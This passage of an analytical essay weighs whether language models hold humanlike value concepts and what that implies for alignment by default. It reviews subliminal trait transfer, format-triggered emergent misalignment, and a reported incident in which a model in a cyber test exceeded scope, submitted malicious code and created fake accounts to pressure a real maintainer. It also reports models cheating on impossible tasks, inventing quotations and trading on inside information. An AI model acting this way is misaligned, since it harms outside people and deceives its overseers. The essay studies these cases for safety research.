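where $\eta$ is the step size. The product can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any task at all moves the student toward the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$ and the guarantee disappears. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) tested this in a small network that learned a task only by copying outputs of the teacher that played no part in the task. Its accuracy was 75% with the teacher's starting weights and under 10% with others, about the same as with no training.

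The link between owls and particular numbers therefore seems to be an accident of one model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared. If the link came from associations in human writing, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama.

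A shared start may not be strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that traits can pass between models without chatbot training even when they differ in starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Transfer can also work in only one direction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that passes traits between models by selecting existing text. A model with a hidden prompt scores pairs of better and worse replies, and researchers train a student model on the pairs that best fit the prompt. Those replies are ordinary prose, so faint traces of meaning might explain why other models can learn from them. That explanation doesn't work for lists of numbers. If the pretraining result holds up, different models must share some of these accidental links, or the links aren't entirely accidental.

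### Token entanglement

One proposed mechanism places the link in the vocabulary itself. To make "owl" likelier, a model can move its final hidden state $h$ a little way, $\varepsilon$, in the direction of that token's output vector, $e_{\text{owl}}$. Because the score of any other token $k$ also depends on $h$, through its own output vector $e_k$, that score changes by

$$\Delta u_k = \varepsilon\; e_{\text{owl}} \cdot e_k$$

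A vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so the tokens' output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. Some unrelated tokens will point partly in the direction of "owl" and become more likely when "owl" does. Zur, Ying and colleagues called this token entanglement and gave the example of "owl" and "087". The link also worked in reverse. Telling a model in a prompt that it loved 087 could make it favour owls, without any training. On their account, an owl-loving teacher writes 087 slightly too often, and a student that learns to do the same also becomes more likely to write "owl".

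Later work suggests that entanglement exists but isn't the main cause of subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues report that when Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data, the trait still transferred. Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the signal to a small number of places in the lists where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Zhao and Zhong compared several ways of predicting which traits would transfer. Across twelve settings, two measures based on entanglement had correlations of −0.13 to 0.44 with the actual results. Another method, which added the teacher's vector to the untrained model and checked which answers became more likely, did much better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81.

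The link in prompts is also weak. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) measured how well the similarity of two output vectors predicted which animal a model would name when told to love a number. The correlation was 0.19 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.11 in one with 70 billion. Two Qwen models, which split numbers into digits, showed no positive link between animals and numbers. These results don't rule out entanglement in particular cases. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), the trait was a favourite digit, and removing the overlap between output vectors stopped it from leaking.

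Which account is right matters to the dispute about alien minds. If entanglement explains subliminal learning, the effect is a quirk of the vocabulary, and a defender of the perceptual view could group it with glitch tokens. That defense would be harder to make if the cause is a steering vector, which acts in the middle layers, where the conceptual core should be.

### A preference that depends on the system prompt

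Nief and colleagues argue that the effect comes from a common shortcut in training. Instead of adjusting all of a model's weights $W_0$, researchers usually freeze them and train a small addition, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions of change the matrices $B$ and $A$ can express, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. With a very low rank, the student learned little of the trait, and with a very high rank, it apparently learned to imitate the numbers without picking up the trait. When Nief and colleagues adjusted all the weights, the preference disappeared, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the effect doesn't require adapters. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which they trained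 through a service whose method isn't public.

Another result from the same experiments fits the perceptual view less well. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen student models under different system prompts on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, then asked the students for their favourite animal under each prompt.

| System prompt in training | Asked as "Qwen" | Asked as "ChatGPT" | Asked with an empty prompt |
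|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

*Share of answers that mentioned wolves, with an adapter of rank 32.*

Within each column, the two figures for mismatched prompts are close, so they are probably how often the model mentions wolves under that prompt anyway. The training had a large effect only when the test repeated a named prompt from training. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen". When the system prompt was empty, training and test shared only the text of the chat template, and the preference became attached to the template's markers. The preference disappeared when the model was trained without a template.

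A marker that opens the user's turn has no meaning related to wolves, but after this training it helps determine which animal the model prefers each time the model reads a prompt.

### Bad behaviour that depends on format

Formats can also bring out traits more harmful than a liking for wolves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report that its rate of bad answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled a coding task.

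Betley and colleagues also trained models on number sequences written by a model told to be evil. The trained models misbehaved mainly when a question had the same form as the training examples. This test is less clean than the owl experiment because some of the numbers, such as 666, have sinister associations that a model could have learned from human writing.

Dubiński and colleagues then mixed ordinary helpful conversations into the insecure code. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, either on their own or with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string (text in quotation marks inside a line of code).

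| Model and share of insecure code | Plain question | Answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | at most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | at most 2.1% | 43.3% |

*Share of misaligned answers.*

The question was the same in both columns, and a decent person wouldn't give crueller advice because the answer had to be in quotation marks. The model may be using the format to infer what kind of text it is in. All the insecure code in its training came with code-like formatting, so that formatting had become a sign that bad behaviour would follow. Cues in a prompt's meaning work the same way. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of safe recipes and poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

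Some triggers are harder to explain as reasonable inferences. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, each with an instruction to put the reply between start and end markers. Dubiński and colleagues tried to confine the persona to role-play by adding a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The model then often called itself Hitler even when the system prompt said "Never adopt any unexpected characters", as long as the question asked for the markers. It seems to have responded more to the words the two prompts shared than to their meaning.

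Format also affects how much a model learns from bad examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote harmful advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell in both cases, by an average of 52.5%. Li and colleagues think examples in the form of advice do more harm because they resemble the test questions, but if so, turning code into advice should have increased misalignment. The rewriting itself may have weakened the examples.

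They also added random tokens to the end of questions for models that had already become misaligned. On a 100-point scale of harmfulness, the average spread between endings was 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. Some of that spread must be chance, since they tried 200 endings with only 30 replies each. But not all of it is, because a measure computed from the original model's hidden states predicted which endings would produce worse answers, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

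### Training effects and alien minds

A defender of the perceptual view can point out that all these results begin with unusual training. Another model did not detect the owl teacher's trait merely by reading its numbers. Training is also unlike anything that happens to a human reader, because it directly adjusts the weights until the outputs match. If a surgeon could adjust someone's brain until she picked random numbers exactly as her owl-loving twin does, she might come to like owls too, and nobody would conclude that her concept of an owl had been alien all along. Zhao and Zhong's results fit this interpretation, since the transferred preferences spread to related things much as a person's might.

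This is a good defence of the claim that models have humanlike concepts, but it works less well for the claim that value concepts govern behaviour. After training on numbers alone, Qwen went from no harmful answers to 29.5%, though the numbers contained no reason to think differently about harm. In the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained, a request for quotation marks made the difference between decent and harmful advice. A model could have an excellent concept of cruelty and still behave like this if its behaviour depends on weights that also respond to formatting.

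An alien-cognition theorist can add that reading and valuing are more separate in people than in models. A person may behave worse in some settings than in others, but the setting usually means something to her, while a template marker has no meaning. The evidence does not show that models ordinarily work this way, because researchers deliberately created nearly all of these effects in narrow experiments, often with adapters. The most relevant exception is a 2026 study by Murray and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues cite. It traced unintended behaviour in leading commercial models to training data in which particular formats happened to occur with particular content.

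## What each view implies for alignment by default

The optimist's case for alignment by default is a chain of three claims and a conclusion:

1. Training on human text gives a model humanlike value concepts.
2. Further training can make those concepts govern what the model does.
3. They go on governing it in unfamiliar situations, and when it searches hard for the best way to reach a goal.
4. So alignment is easier than many researchers feared.

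Tokenization and formatting failures bear on whether a model's concepts are humanlike and whether they hold up in unfamiliar situations. They are hardly evidence about whether training can make those concepts govern action, since a model that miscounts letters might be very honest or not honest at all. Comparing the values models endorse with the ones they act on, as *Knowing But Not Doing* did, gives better evidence about that.

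### Wentworth's estimate

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gave an early version of the argument and assigned probabilities to it. It holds that a system could predict people well without representing their values in a way anyone could locate. A simulation of every molecule in someone's body would contain that person's values somewhere, but nobody could point to them. Trees would be just as hard to find in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks that learn by prediction often represent trees simply, for example by the activity of one neuron.

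Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about an object that is still relevant far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules don't affect anything on the other side of the forest, so a system with limited capacity does better to ignore them. Wentworth expects "human" to be the same kind of abstraction, with values as one of its components, much as a branching pattern is a component of "tree". In the essay, Wentworth puts the chance that predictive systems develop a simple representation of human values at about 70%. Wentworth has since become more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but is less sure about human values themselves.

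The essay is much less hopeful about getting a model to act on that representation. Any data about what people want is only a proxy for it. If human raters score a model's answers, the model can learn to do what is good or to do what raters approve of, and the two differ whenever a rater makes a mistake. A model that already represents human values might use them because that is the easiest way to score well. But the data would have to be accurate enough to point to those values and too noisy for the model to discover that predicting the raters works even better. "This window may not even exist," Wentworth writes, and gives this step a 10% to 20% chance. With the middle of that range, the whole path has a probability of

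$$0.7 \times 0.15 \approx 0.1$$

If research on hidden states proved that every model has humanlike value concepts, the 70% would become 100% and the total would rise to 15%. If everyone halved the 70% because of tokenization and formatting quirks, the total would fall to about 5%. On Wentworth's numbers, either change would move the odds by only about five percentage points, because most of the doubt is about whether the concepts govern action.

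### The more confident version

By late 2025, some optimists thought alignment by default was already happening. They argued that each new generation of models followed its developers' intentions better than the last, despite heavier training on rewards. In a test by Apollo Research, a trading agent built on ChatGPT bought shares on inside information after its managers put it under pressure. The optimists interpret this as the agent doing what it took its managers to want. The agent almost never did this when a system prompt strongly discouraged it, and did it nearly every time when the prompt strongly encouraged it. The optimists also cite Cundy and Gleave (2025), who rewarded a model according to a simple lie detector applied to its hidden states, and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. On this view, models learn good and bad from human text, later training quickly pulls them toward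 the good, and each aligned model can help supervise the next.

One critic asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document that it could not read. ChatGPT invented some that looked like what he wanted, and when he insisted on real ones, it invented more. He took this as a sign that training had rewarded looking helpful. Others thought it was ordinary hallucination, since a made-up quotation will resemble the one requested. The perceptual view can explain why ChatGPT had no quotations to give, but not why it didn't say so, just as missing letters don't explain why GPT-3.5 failed to spell out "strawberry" before counting. Anthropic's documentation describes a case with no reading problem, in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks even when the prompt asked it to report that a task was impossible.

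### Do competence and good conduct fail together?

*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (Davis, 2023) presents the wider dispute as a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. They discuss the repetition trap, in which a model without chatbot training gets stuck repeating a phrase. Doomimir thinks this illustrates why alignment is hard, and argues that although the model does well on text like its training data, its failure on slightly different text shows that it never absorbed anyone's preferences. Simplicia replies that the model isn't pursuing some other goal either, since its competence has failed along with its good behaviour and a three-line program could produce the same output.

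The perceptual view implies Simplicia's reply for most input-level quirks. A model that answers " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute" can't read the word, so it can't do much harm with it. If all failures were like this, unfamiliar inputs would make models useless before they made them dangerous, and developers could treat quirks as engineering faults.

A failure is dangerous when a model stops behaving well but remains competent. Davis's second dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), describes a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the program still went to the right-hand end. Simplicia finds this unsurprising because going right and getting the coin were the same thing in training. She adds that putting the coin in random places in a few percent of the training games fixed the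 problem. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have identified the failure beforehand, and expects a language model to contain thousands like it.

With some format effects, as with the game player, the model stays competent but behaves badly. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code gave fluent, harmful advice when they had to answer as a Python string, but almost never did so otherwise. Safety training also does not always carry over to unusual encodings of text that a model can still understand. Competence and good conduct often fail together, but developers can't count on that, even when a failure depends on the input's form.

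Davis's characters also argue about whether training can make value concepts control a model's behavior, a question that tokenization and formatting failures can't settle. Doomimir accepts that a chatbot must represent a nice person to predict what one would say, but sees no reason why this representation should end up controlling the system. Doomimir compares it to a worker's beliefs about what the boss wants, which don't take control of the worker's brain. Simplicia answers that this comparison, like the actress analogy, assumes an agent who existed before the beliefs, whereas a language model has no separate self that consults its predictions.

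They also disagree about errors in human feedback. Simplicia points out that networks can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. If the random labels fall evenly across the ten digits, the correct digit gets three labels and each of the others gets two, so the correct label is still the most common. Wentworth's argument could allow for this kind of noise. But if most raters prefer a flattering answer to a true one, they make the same error, and the wrong label becomes the most common. The digit experiment therefore suggests that training can tolerate careless raters, but it doesn't address raters whom a model has learned to please.

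### Weird squiggles

An adversarial example is an input changed in a way that people would ignore, or might not even notice, but that makes a network go badly wrong. The standard case is a photograph with a tiny change spread across the whole image. Doomimir argues that any function learned by trial and error will have "weird squiggles" around such inputs, where it departs from what its designers meant. On the alien-cognition view, the known quirks are a few samples from a vast space of behaviour that nobody has tested.

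Testing covers that space slowly. If researchers try $n$ inputs at random and see no failures, the highest failure rate $p$ that they can't rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail in 0.03% of conversations, or 300,000 times in a billion. This estimate assumes that the conversations resemble the tests.

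Simplicia doubts that the squiggles are arbitrary. Adversarial examples often exploit features that help a network classify its training images, although people don't notice them. In those cases, the network has learned something true but fragile, and further training on such examples can correct it. She also cites two programs that learned word meanings from different collections of text. The lists of numbers they produced looked unrelated, but once each word was described by its similarity to a shared set of other words, the results were nearly the same. If what the programs learned were arbitrary, their results would not match so closely.

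Both characters can find support in the quirks that researchers have explained. Claude lost track of a line's length when it saw "@@" because it misapplied a cue that is useful in computer code, as Simplicia would expect. A glitch token comes from a gap in training. Neither suggests a hidden goal, and developers can repair both. But repairing the known squiggles doesn't show how many are left, so the perceptual view gives better grounds for optimism about each quirk than about their total number.

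### Will future inputs be chosen to make models fail?

Doomimir worries about squiggles because he expects a powerful AI to search for the best plan. Suppose that one plan in a million is terrible but looks excellent to the AI because of a flaw in how it judges plans. If it considers $N$ plans drawn at random, the chance that at least one of them is of this kind is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$$

If each plan independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being terrible but looking excellent to the AI, a search through 100 plans has a 0.01% chance of including at least one such plan. A search through ten million has a 99.995% chance, and the AI is likely to choose such a plan because it looks excellent. A flaw too rare to appear in ordinary use can therefore determine what a system does when it searches through enough plans.

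Barnett and colleagues object that failures on inputs chosen to make today's models fail are a poor guide to future systems, whose inputs won't be chosen that way. Millions of people already use AI every day in situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting against them. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI much more intelligent than people would constantly be in situations unlike its training, because it would have more options and could invent new ones, much as most of the food in a modern shop would have been extreme by the standards of people's ancestors.

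They add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, and cite a theorem about linear optimization. For example, suppose an AI has 100 units of money for two fertilizers. The first yields 3 kilograms of strawberries per unit and the second 2.9:

$$\text{maximize } 3x + 2.9y \quad \text{subject to } x + y \le 100, \;\; x, y \ge 0$$

The best solution spends the whole budget on the first fertilizer and gets 300 kilograms instead of 290. If that fertilizer poisons the river and nobody included the river in the problem, the AI accepts as much poisoning as the budget allows, for a gain of about 3%.

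Barnett and colleagues are probably right that no enemy will write most of a future system's inputs, but the worry about search doesn't depend on an enemy. An AI searching for a better plan selects for cases where its own judgement is wrong. Their appeal to everyday use has a related weakness, because people mostly ask today's chatbots for things that don't require searching through millions of plans.

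Yudkowsky and Soares have a harder time using tokenization and layout failures in particular to support their view. The future conditions they describe are new in content, like ice cream, whereas a question mark between two worked examples is new only in form. An AI that invents a new technology will presumably still read about it in ordinary tokens. The Minecraft players walled into a box for their own protection are much closer to what they fear, because Claude understood the request to protect someone and found a solution nobody wanted. In the resources for *If Anyone Builds It*, they also warn against assuming that lessons from current models will transfer to superintelligence, and this applies to alarming lessons too.

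### Shared concepts and bad conduct

Both sides tend to argue as if humanlike concepts meant safety and alien ones meant danger. But how a model represents values and how it behaves are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Safe conduct | Bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike value concepts | The outcome that alignment by default promises | A model calls an attack harmful when asked, but carries it out |
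| Alien value concepts | A model's odd version of honesty rules out the lies that matter | A model takes over the world for a goal no human would have |

Something close to the top right-hand case happened in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access, that its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, and that it went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

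Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by replaying the episode with simulated internet responses. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the situation.

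With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25. The optimists' claim that a model behaves once it knows what it isn't supposed to do therefore held 22 times out of 25, and only after someone had spelled out the prohibition. (Such instructions would normally be in the prompt, where they might work better than in a summary.)

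Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and did depended partly on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, possibly in part because it seemed more aware that someone might be testing its alignment.

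The perceptual view explains little here, because the relevant facts were in plain words in the summary and the model could use them when questioned. In many attacks, the models never mentioned harm to real people in their written reasoning. When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave bad reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers write such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and every invalid argument of this kind that they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real.

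People also talk themselves into believing that what they want to do is harmless, so the failure doesn't look especially alien. But alignment by default requires models to behave well, so this resemblance to people doesn't support it. The failure also gives optimists less reason to rely on reading models' written reasoning, because a monitor that accepts a model's bad excuse for an attack will miss the attack.

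The replays were simulations, a limitation that is hard to avoid. Models that suspected this were right, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected it too often. But the original project and its maintainer were real.

### Alien concepts and safe conduct

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that current methods may well produce AIs with strange drives, but denies that this makes disaster the default. He argues that an AI that remade the world according to its own values would need almost exactly the right ones. He thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to take certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, because this leaves more room for error.

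Adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person can fool an image classifier, so it evidently doesn't recognize cats the way people do, yet it correctly identifies cats in most new photographs. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty in every test but differs from it in some other cases. Two honest people can disagree about odd hypothetical cases without either being untrustworthy. The AI is safe if schmonesty forbids the same lies as honesty in the dangerous situations the AI will actually face.

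This depends on using the concept to sort actions rather than maximizing it. To recognize a cat in a new photograph, a model needs a concept that only roughly matches the human one, whereas producing the most catlike image possible would expose every difference between them. Carlsmith notes that pessimists have an argument that slightly wrong values lead to disaster under extreme optimization, but no comparable argument about slightly wrong rules for refusing dangerous actions.

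An AI that searches through enough plans could still find gaps in those rules. If a rule fails to forbid one dangerous plan in a million, an AI that examines ten million plans in pursuit of some other goal will probably find a gap. Carlsmith treats this as one of the main unsolved problems, and it applies to AIs with human concepts too. An AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty could also look for a way to seize power without lying. His remedies include limiting an AI's options and testing it thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it dangerous options.

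The formatting experiments show what schmonesty could look like in practice. The models trained on insecure code would have passed a test made of plain questions, yet they behaved badly in a format common in AI agents' work. Researchers can therefore measure whether an alien concept overlaps with the human one where it matters, provided that they vary the form of their tests as well as the content. Carlsmith also suggests keeping some of these tests out of training, because a developer who trains on every failure has no tests left for measuring the overlap.

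Wentworth and Carlsmith both expect the first capable AIs to help align their successors, but they require different things of those AIs. Wentworth thinks alignment by default is unlikely to survive large increases in ability, so the first aligned AI would have to find better methods, and nobody would have a sure way to check that it was aligned. Small faults could also grow, since a system that had learned to look good would design a successor that was better at it. Wentworth therefore wants an AI with a basically correct grasp of human values, and roughly halves the odds of success for the long term.

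Carlsmith hopes that AIs about as reliable as today's chatbots would be enough. If a few copies went wrong on especially weird inputs, the great majority could help deal with them. But copies of one model share a tokenizer and weights, so a layout that misleads one will tend to mislead every copy that receives it. Using a different model as the monitor would reduce this risk, though in AISI's replays, models from two companies both tended to attack a person even though they said the attack would harm that person.
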